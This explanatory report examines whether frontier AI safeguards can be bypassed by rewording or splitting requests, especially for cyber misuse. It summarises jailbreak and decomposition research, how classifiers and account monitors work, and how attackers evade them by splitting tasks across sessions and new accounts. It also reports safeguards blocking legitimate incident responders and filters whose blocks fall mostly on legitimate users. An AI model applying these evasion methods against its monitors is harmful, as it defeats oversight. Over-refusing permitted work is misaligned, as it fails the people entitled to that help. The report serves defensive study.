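# Can the safeguards of frontier AI models be bypassed one question at a time, and what does that mean for cyber misuse?

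## The claim, and the safeguards it is about

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers expect some users to seek help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm, so they add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, scan requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and limit who can use the riskiest functions. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Developers and governments look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying, with permission, to defeat it.

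A common criticism is that these measures protect very little. The usual example comes from chemistry. A model refuses a direct question about a dangerous compound, but answers when the same person rewords the question or asks about the parts one at a time. Critics conclude that anyone with some patience can get any information the model has. Official assessments partly support this criticism. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by experts from many countries, users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

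### Three claims in one story

The chemistry story contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that a person can avoid a refusal by rewording the request. The second is that they can put a blocked answer together from separate answers. The third is that what they end up with is of real use for causing harm.

Red-teaming is most directly relevant to bypassing safeguards by rewording a request. A single success shows only that one request got through on one day, so it is more useful to measure how often rewording works and how much effort it takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to some large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for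 no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without its safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

Splitting, which research papers call decomposition, means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Unlike rewording, it can succeed even when every safeguard works as intended, because the developer may be willing to let the model answer each question and only the combination is harmful. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Evidence for the claim has to show both that the parts get past the safeguards and that they fit together into something that works. Someone also has to choose the parts, and a person who knows exactly which questions to ask may already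 know much of the answer. This is less of an obstacle if another model can choose them.

The claim about usefulness depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A transcript of a model answering a forbidden question is weak evidence of uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions, about its own jailbreak results, that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Researchers can get better evidence by giving people the same task with and without the model, or by checking whether weaker models and ordinary software reach the same result. Records of real attacks also help when they show what the attackers gained.

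### How a bypass can succeed and add nothing

Part of the explanation is where developers set the boundary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this zone the safety margin. A minor jailbreak defeats a safeguard without giving the user anything very dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that such a jailbreak gets into the margin, or into ambiguous territory just beyond it, but does not reach the core behaviours that the classifiers exist to block.

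Other tools may also supply the same help. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general-release model, to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, which is a reason for caution. But comparison with weaker models is the right kind of test, and this one suggests that the bypass worked but provided almost no help beyond what weaker models could already give.

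Uplift depends on what else is available, so it can change even when the model stays the same. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker large uplift, but a model that finds it today gives none because every scanner now detects it.

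The risk also depends on how much effort a bypass takes. Clymer and colleagues account for this with an "uplift model", which estimates how a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm grows with the time t spent trying. That chance is P₀(t) without the AI system and P₁(t) with the safeguarded system, where part of t must be spent getting around the safeguards. The added risk depends on the difference P₁(t) − P₀(t), averaged over the amounts of time people are willing to spend. Suppose a model would save someone forty hours of work, but finding a jailbreak takes sixty. That person could bypass the safeguards but would lose twenty hours by doing so. The calculation relies on expert guesses about how long novices would persist, and the estimated risk rises once somebody publishes a working jailbreak that others can copy in minutes.

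Finally, a single answer rarely gives an attacker a whole plan. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of defence.

Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models' answers worse, which would have limited their usefulness to attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this loss shrinks as models improve. On benchmarks of multiple-choice science questions, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Degraded answers are therefore no longer a reliable reason to doubt that jailbroken models can help attackers who ask them questions. They may still hinder long autonomous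 tasks, since the loss was 40% in a preliminary test on an agentic task.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful ones. OpenAI counts a technique as universal if it works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an easy procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as it would without safeguards. Someone with a universal jailbreak doesn't need to split a task, because the model will take the whole request, but someone with a narrow one may need a new trick at every stage of an attack. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*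 describes a later one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks.

### Why the wording of a cyber request settles so little

A defender who wants to repair a program and an intruder who wants to break into it may both give a model the source code and ask, in identical words, for the security flaws. Knowledge or help that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes is called dual use. Most cybersecurity questions are dual use because defending a system requires finding out how someone could attack it. Defenders even write working exploits to learn which flaws to repair first.

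Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits help that benefits attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. Its "high-risk dual use" group includes the daily work of professional testers, such as exploit development and authorised attempts to break into a client's network. Scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools already find count as low-risk dual use. Debugging and installing patches are benign. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request seldom contains trustworthy evidence of either.

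A developer can also change what it blocks from one model to the next. With Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided to allow vulnerability discovery in source code for all users, while widening the safety margin because the model was more capable. A refusal is therefore a poor sign of how dangerous a question is, because it reflects a developer's decision about one model at one time.

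### One request, followed through the layers

No developer relies on a single safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards prevent people who can use a system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep threat actors from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The request to find flaws in a program shows what information each kind can use.

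The model itself is the layer that refusal training shapes. It has the request and the conversation so far, including any purpose the user has stated, but it cannot check that purpose. It ordinarily has no information from the user's other conversations unless the developer supplies some signal from them. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. The same request can therefore get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

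Classifiers work alongside the model. In the set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, one classifier screens the incoming request, and another reads the request and the answer together before the user receives anything. Reading both helps because a disguised request can still lead to a plainly harmful answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that extends this by judging each answer in the context of its conversation. To save computation, it runs the expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheaper one has flagged. Some newer systems also examine the model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it produces its text. SC Media reported that Fable 5's cyber safeguards screen activations first, and a classifier then makes the final decision about anything flagged.

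OpenAI combines several of these methods for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk material. In some higher-risk uses, the system also pauses an answer partway if the model's activations suggest harmful content is coming, and a separate check then clears or blocks the answer.

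Classifiers are separate from the model, so persuading the model not to refuse does not defeat them. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* drew this distinction during the public argument over Fable 5 and chemistry. Classifiers are weak against splitting when they don't check the split requests together. A stateless check evaluates each request alone, while a stateful check also uses earlier requests, sessions or accounts. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect that ten innocent questions together lead toward something harmful, provided the user asks all ten in the same conversation. If the user opens a new conversation for each question, the classifier only ever checks one innocent question at a time.

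Account monitoring is meant to fill that gap. When an account's activity passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then tighten the blocking, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. Reviewers can find a pattern in requests that each looked acceptable, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. But they usually find it after the user has received some of the answers, and only in records that the developer has kept. For this reason, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defends the company's rule of keeping customers' data from the model for 30 days, even though the rule harms its relations with customers. Reviewers may also fail to connect two accounts that belong to one person, and one company's records do not cover what that person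 asked a rival's model.

Access limits are based on who is asking, which the wording of a request may not reveal. Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for the public, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners in defensive security. OpenAI offers vetted defenders a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model had the ability in both cases, but the user's status determined whether it was available. Vetting establishes who somebody is and what work they are permitted to do. It cannot guarantee that they will stay within that work or that nobody has stolen their account, and OpenAI lists both among its risks.

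Any finding about a bypass can go out of date because developers keep updating their safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains its model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Such repairs work better against a wording that should never have worked than against splitting a harmful task into separate questions, because the developer wants the model to keep answering most of those questions.

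All these layers depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can then run the model without the developer's classifiers, account reviews or access limits, and can modify it to remove its refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the limits on safeguarding such models as fundamental. Someone who has removed an open-weight model's safeguards has no reason to reword requests or split them up. Open-weight models also affect the case for safeguarding closed ones, because people can already use them. If an open-weight model can do a task, jailbreaking a closed model to do it equally well provides little or no uplift.

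## What a check on single requests can decide in theory

A stateless check judges a request from its text alone, which is not enough for some requests. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were investigating a break-in to its systems and gave commercial frontier models the intruder's commands and exploit code to analyse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead used an open-weight model on the company's own computers.

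As Siddik (2026) states in general terms in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a filter that reads only a piece of exploit code has no information about who sent it. One company's account illustrates this limit, but it does not show that hosted models generally fail people in this position.

### The ambiguity argument

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this argument exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that the sender is an attacker divided by the probability that the sender is a legitimate user:

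posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone reads the request, that its sender is an attacker. The posterior odds are the odds after reading it. The likelihood ratio, P(request | attacker) ÷ P(request | legitimate user), is how many times more likely an attacker is to send the request than a legitimate user is. If both are equally likely to send it, the ratio is 1 and reading the request doesn't change the odds. A better classifier would not help in that case, because the text contains no evidence of which kind of user sent it.

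Most requests carry some evidence, so it matters how much the two groups overlap. A result from statistics called Le Cam's lemma gives the best performance that any check can reach. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use it to study how well a detector can separate AI-written text from human writing, but it holds for any two groups. For requests it becomes:

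share of attacks missed + share of legitimate requests blocked ≥ 1 − TV

TV stands for total variation distance, the most that attackers and legitimate users can differ in how likely they are to send a request from any one set. It is 0 when both groups send the same requests in the same proportions, and 1 when their requests never overlap. When TV is 0, a check that blocks 95% of attackers' requests also blocks 95% of legitimate ones. When it is 0.1, a check that blocks 1% of legitimate requests can block at most 11% of attackers' requests.

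The lemma does not establish how large the distance is for real cyber requests. Siddik cautions that attackers and responders may send different requests in practice, and that a filter without information about the sender need not have any particular error rate. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes tests with deliberately ambiguous requests. People found them hard to judge. For the one about a cyberattack, 42.1% of responses were neutral or unsure and 34.7% leaned towards refusal. A filter that read only the request still blocked many of the ambiguous requests, but the researchers did not measure how many harmless requests it would also block.

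A model that is unsure about the sender also doesn't have to give full help. It can offer an explanation that leaves out anything directly usable for harm, or its developer can rule out certain kinds of help for everyone.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that runs much faster than the model can miss evidence that is present in the text, because it cannot extract it in time. This differs from the ambiguity argument, in which the text contains no evidence and more time would not help. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that certain problems cannot be solved quickly, and it concerns specially constructed models whose behaviour, the authors concede, may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a filtering method that works for every possible model, but it does not estimate how often filters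 fail on current ones. It also does not cover checks that use the model's internal activations, as some of Fable 5's safeguards do.

### Why rare attackers make accurate filters look bad

Most of the requests a filter blocks can be legitimate, even when the text of a request helps distinguish attackers from other users. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 of them from attackers, and a filter catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It blocks 950 requests from attackers and 49,950 legitimate ones, so more than 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

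An attacker's request is 19 times as likely to trigger this filter as a legitimate one (95% ÷ 5%), so a block is strong evidence of an attack. But the prior odds that a request comes from an attacker are only 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 19 gives odds of about 1 to 53 for a blocked request. For half of all blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, the filter could wrongly block only about 0.1% of legitimate requests.

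Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting about 20 of them. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained.

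A developer may tolerate more errors from an automatic block than from an alarm that a person must investigate. In the invented example, blocking is worthwhile if letting an attacker's request through does more than about 53 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. A request for ransomware plausibly meets that threshold, but a routine search for bugs is much less likely to. The calculation treats every attacker's request as equally harmful, although one of the 50 that the filter misses could do far more harm than the others.

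### Adding up weak evidence

A stateful check can combine requests that would reveal little separately. In another invented example, the prior odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 1,000, and the account sends ten requests, each of which an attacker is 1.5 times as likely to send as a legitimate user. One request raises the odds only to about 1 to 667. All ten multiply the prior odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises them to about 1 to 17. That is a probability below 6%, too low to justify an accusation but perhaps high enough for a closer look. After 17 such requests, the odds would be nearly even. If attackers and legitimate users were equally likely to send each request, even a thousand requests would not change the odds.

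Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of this for independent samples. If the two groups differ at all, enough samples will separate them, but the number needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the groups. Groups half as far apart therefore take about four times as many samples to separate.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the requests are independent within each group, meaning that once we know whether a user is an attacker or legitimate, one request gives no information about the next. Real requests often don't meet this condition. A professional tester who examines one program will ask ten related questions because the job requires them. If the first question makes the other nine equally predictable for both groups, those nine have a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 667. A monitor that multiplied anyway would count the same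 evidence ten times and wrongly flag the busiest professionals.

Dependence can also hide evidence. Ten requests may each have a ratio of 1 while the full set is much commoner among attackers, because together the answers supply everything that one attack needs. The correct calculation covers both cases by comparing the probability of the whole series:

P(all ten requests | attacker) ÷ P(all ten requests | legitimate user)

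This ratio is much harder to estimate, because that requires knowing how both groups behave over time. Chakraborty and colleagues also extend their theorem to samples that depend on one another. In their model, a detector needs more samples when the dependence is stronger.

In practice, a monitor uses scores from another model rather than true likelihood ratios. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning a running series of such scores into an alarm. The simplest method sounds the alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold, which the developer sets using labelled examples to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. It performed about as well as more complex statistical tests that accumulate evidence, and raised alarms earlier.

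The quality of the scores mattered more. The simple monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset when they used a scoring model trained for the task. Every monitor caught fewer than 80% on a different set of red-team conversations, where the scoring model was a general-purpose one. The control on false alarms also depends on future traffic resembling the labelled examples, and attackers have reason to behave differently.

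### When the service cannot link the requests

The ten-request example assumed the service knew one person had sent them all. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that attackers may try to evade such tracking by changing accounts. If each of the ten requests came from a new account, the service would have ten separate cases, each at odds of 1 to 667.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out the best that any defence could do against an attacker who splits a harmful task across identities that the service cannot connect. The service refuses the task when someone asks for it directly, and the attacker's own model cannot complete it. But the service would give each piece to an ordinary user, so the attacker requests the pieces separately and combines the answers elsewhere.

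In their analysis, the defender has the complete history of requests, every link between accounts that the service can establish, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which piece each request would supply. It lacks only knowledge of who combines the answers. It must allow or block each request before answering.

Even this defender cannot resolve some cases. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece. They may belong to three unconnected programmers or to one attacker. The service's records are the same in both cases, so any defence that relies on them will act the same way. Suspicion scores, summaries and the model's activations do not help, because the service computes them all from the same requests.

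The authors then calculate what protection costs. They assume that the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, and that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from legitimate requests for the same piece. They call this second condition role exchangeability. The lowest rate of attack success that the defender can achieve is then:

attack success = 1 − B/D, or 0 if B is larger than D

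B is the expected number of legitimate requests for these pieces that the defender blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Since the attacker needs every piece of a task, the defender only has to block the piece that legitimate users request least, so D is the sum of legitimate requests for each task's least-requested piece. Suppose there is a single task with three pieces, which legitimate users request 50, 30 and 20 times. D is then 20. If the defender is willing to block five legitimate requests on average, B is 5 and it can stop the attack a quarter of the time, which leaves the attacker a 75% chance of success.

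Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. When all requests came from new, indistinguishable identities, stopping every attack required blocking 17.54% of the legitimate ones. If the defender may block only 1%, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%. The blocking percentages are shares of the legitimate requests for these pieces, not of all a service's traffic. If such requests made up 2% of the total, blocking 17.54% of them would affect about 0.35% of all requests, though those refusals would fall on people doing similar technical work.

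This result depends heavily on role exchangeability, which can fail in a way that helps the defender. If legitimate users send their requests from established, recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, a new account is evidence that a request comes from the attacker. In the paper's most favourable arrangement, the defender could stop every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of the legitimate requests for the same pieces.

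Retries weaken this protection. The authors' second theorem allows up to R attempts at each piece, and it assumes that attackers' and legitimate users' retries also look alike:

attack success = 1 − β ÷ (d × [R − (R − 1)β]), again never below 0

Here β is the share of legitimate requests that the defender blocks, including retries, and d replaces D and is measured as a share of legitimate demand. For small β, allowing R attempts divides the protection by roughly R. With a 1% limit on false blocks, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen, even in the favourable arrangement.

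Part of this effect arises because the formula counts each time a legitimate user is blocked. To stop an attacker who retries, the defender has to keep blocking, which also blocks the same legitimate user several times. If the formula instead counts the share of legitimate users who never get an answer, R drops out. This helps little if the defender's decisions vary from one attempt to the next, because a persistent attacker will eventually get each piece through.

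The practical defences that Sun and colleagues tested did worse than the ideal one. Sun and colleagues limited false blocks to 1% of legitimate requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best practical defence within those limits let 97.64% of one-attempt attacks succeed. A hypothetical defender that could see who was combining the answers stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate requests. The ideal defender therefore lacks information about the sender, which better reasoning about the requests cannot supply.

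The theorems assume that the pieces combine into something that works. During task preparation, with no defence in place, the pieces combined successfully for 262 of 491 candidates, all of them small synthetic programming problems with automatic tests. Whether larger harmful tasks can also be split and recombined is a question for experiments.

### Evidence from outside the request

Attackers may also leave more traces than the theorems assume. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model judge each suspicious group as a whole. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false alarm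 rate caught 55%. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

This finding is compatible with the limit Sun and colleagues proved. The harmless traffic in the simulation was ordinary coding and web sessions, so the attackers' requests stood out because they resembled one another. When Sun and colleagues added legitimate users who wanted exactly the same pieces as the attackers, an adapted version of the monitor blocked almost nothing within the permitted limits. The adapted version used a smaller language model, with about two billion parameters, so the comparison is uneven. Sun and colleagues also say that public data do not show how often people combine answers outside a service or how reliably services can link accounts. Without those data, nobody can say which simulation is closer to real traffic.

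The theorems also do not rule out measures that bring in new information or make new identities harder to obtain. Sun and colleagues list payment, reputation, limits on the number of requests, permissions that cover only a defined job, and reliable links between accounts. A service can also restrict the tools through which people use the answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already taken a similar position in *LLM Censorship* (2023), arguing that filtering text cannot guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness, partly because users can assemble forbidden material from permitted answers. They recommended treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

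Vetting users changes the prior odds in Bayes' rule. Suppose 1 in 1,000 general users is an attacker but only 1 in 100,000 vetted users is. An ambiguous request leaves both figures unchanged, yet the service has much better grounds for answering the vetted user. The benefit depends on how trustworthy the vetting is. Siddik considers confirmation of a responder's role stronger evidence than the user's own word only if an independent party issues it for a limited time, can revoke it and keeps auditable records. Even then, a genuine responder may not have that confirmation ready on the day of a break-in.

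## Experiments on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

The limits Sun and colleagues proved assume that the answers to a split task fit together into something that works. Experiments can test that assumption. Researchers usually take a task that a strong model refuses, send the model harmless-looking parts of it, and have a weaker model without safeguards combine the answers. They measure the uplift by comparing the result with what the weaker model achieves alone.

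### A strong, safe model paired with a weak, unsafe one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The models they used are now long out of date. They observed that many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. An attacker can give the difficult work to a frontier model and the harmful work to a weak model that rarely refuses.

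In the main test, the attacker wanted a working program with a particular security flaw. The test covered 300 combinations of program and flaw, and GPT-4 judged whether each result worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, never succeeded alone because it almost always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded alone in 2% of cases. Together, the two models succeeded in 43%. When Llama split the task and did every part itself, its success rate rose only to 3.3%, so nearly all the gain came from the stronger model's help.

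The gain varied greatly between weak models. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, but the larger Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B reached 4%. Jones and colleagues accept that a competent programmer could plant such a flaw by hand, but argue that combining models matters when an attacker wants to automate the work or when the models can do things that people cannot. Testing either model alone would have missed the risk from combining them.

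### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong

Many tests of misuse cannot measure uplift, according to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. Weak open-weight models can already do the tasks in some of these tests, and strong models do the tasks in others without refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions from WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

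The researchers therefore built new question sets, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones and kept only those that passed three filters. Three strong models that would answer the question had to agree on the answer, a Claude model had to refuse the question, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed, along with some on cybersecurity.

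The main results are for the 50 biology questions. The table shows the share that each model answered correctly when asked directly, when attacked with the most successful of four ordinary jailbreaks, and when a small open-weight model split each question into parts and combined the answers.

| Model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
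| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

For most of these models, splitting worked about as well as an ordinary jailbreak. GPT-5 was the clear exception, because it resisted ordinary jailbreaks far better than the other models, but splitting still recovered half of the answers. This result comes from one model and 50 questions, though we would expect it if developers find it easier to train a model against disguised requests than against harmless-looking ones.

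The gap between GPT-5's direct and split scores overstates the uplift, because refusals count as wrong answers and push the direct score close to zero. A better baseline is the small model alone, which an attacker could use instead. It did about as well as random guessing, which gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Splitting also didn't make every part look harmless, as GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%.

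Brown and colleagues found that splitting lowered accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer directly. An attacker therefore gains from splitting only where the model would otherwise refuse. The finding also rules out one alternative explanation of the main result, that splitting a question simply gives the models more chances to think about it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, considers it unlikely that an attacker could get significant uplift through seemingly benign questions, because Anthropic designed its classifiers to block such attempts. The two Claude models in the table came out before Anthropic deployed those classifiers, so the experiment does not test the claim.

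Brown and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognise the parts. They scored monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

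Their stateful defence keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history and judges them together. This raised the trained classifier's AUC on split questions only from 0.76 to 0.79, but Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms became a much bigger problem when harmful requests made up a smaller share of the user's history.

The "harmless" users in the test were asking about parts of WMDP questions, which also deal with hazardous biology, so they were harder to tell apart from attackers than ordinary users would be. But AUC doesn't account for how rare attackers are, so a monitor that scores 0.86 could still raise mostly false alarms on a real service, for the reason Axelsson gave.

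### Questions asked in separate sessions

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who asks each question in a new conversation and combines the answers elsewhere. They collected 600 harmful aims from several fields. An open-weight model with its refusals removed turned each aim into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. The researchers changed only the model that answered the questions, testing GPT-5.2, a DeepSeek model, and three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

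The models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% outright and partly refused another 19.2%, though the authors note that a partial refusal can still contain useful fragments. These rates are much lower than GPT-5's in the biology test. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since Brown and colleagues kept only questions that a Claude model had refused, and developers are especially strict about biology.

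Four AI judges then compared the combined answers in pairs and from each pair chose the one that would give more practical help towards the harmful aim. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models tended to win. These comparisons only rank the models against one another, so a winning answer could still be of little use to an attacker.

Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect more capable models to be more useful for splitting. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful answer, a model that imitates the data more closely will supply those ingredients more reliably. Their theorem compares two probabilities that the combined answers contain something forbidden, one for the model and one for a perfect imitator of its training data:

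difference between the two probabilities ≤ √(kΔ ÷ 2)

Here k is the number of questions and Δ measures how far the model's answers are from perfect imitation. As Δ shrinks, the model's risk must approach the risk in the data, which may be higher or lower than the model's current risk. The theorem therefore does not imply that larger models are always more dangerous.

The bound is also hard to apply to real models. With five questions, it reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and it then excludes nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Δ covers a whole answer, so tiny differences on each of several hundred words could easily add up to more than 0.4. The researchers' experiments with small models are more informative. The models were trained on text that contained the supporting facts for 100 sets of everyday instructions but not the instructions themselves, and the larger models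 assigned the missing instructions a higher probability.

Their proposed defence searches past requests for ones that may serve the same aim as a new request, then has a guard model judge the new request alongside them. Ordinary search tools match wording or topics, which works poorly here because the parts of one task can look unrelated. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to match requests by purpose. When they reworded the test requests, this model's top ten results included 64.9% of the related requests, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose tool, which was more than 25 times as large.

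Retrieving more related requests helped the four guard models catch more of the harmful cases. They caught between 39% and 54% with one retrieved request and between 59% and 77% with five. With five, between 86% and 95% of the cases they flagged were harmful, but that share would be lower on a service where harmful requests are rarer than in the test.

The researchers then hid the test requests among 50,000 real user queries. The search model's top result came from the same task as the test request 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking requests with different aims for each test request. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models found a correct top match for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones. The researchers present the method as an aid to monitoring, not as a complete defence that is ready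 to deploy. It would require a service to store and search sensitive conversations, and could wrongly combine a harmless user's unrelated questions into something that looks dangerous.

### How accurate the answers are after a bypass

An attacker needs correct answers as well as willing ones. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines a measure of the accuracy that a jailbreak costs:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

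The calculation excludes refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the jailbreak's success rate. If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. In tests of eight jailbreaks on models from 2024, the tax ranged from almost zero to more than 90%.

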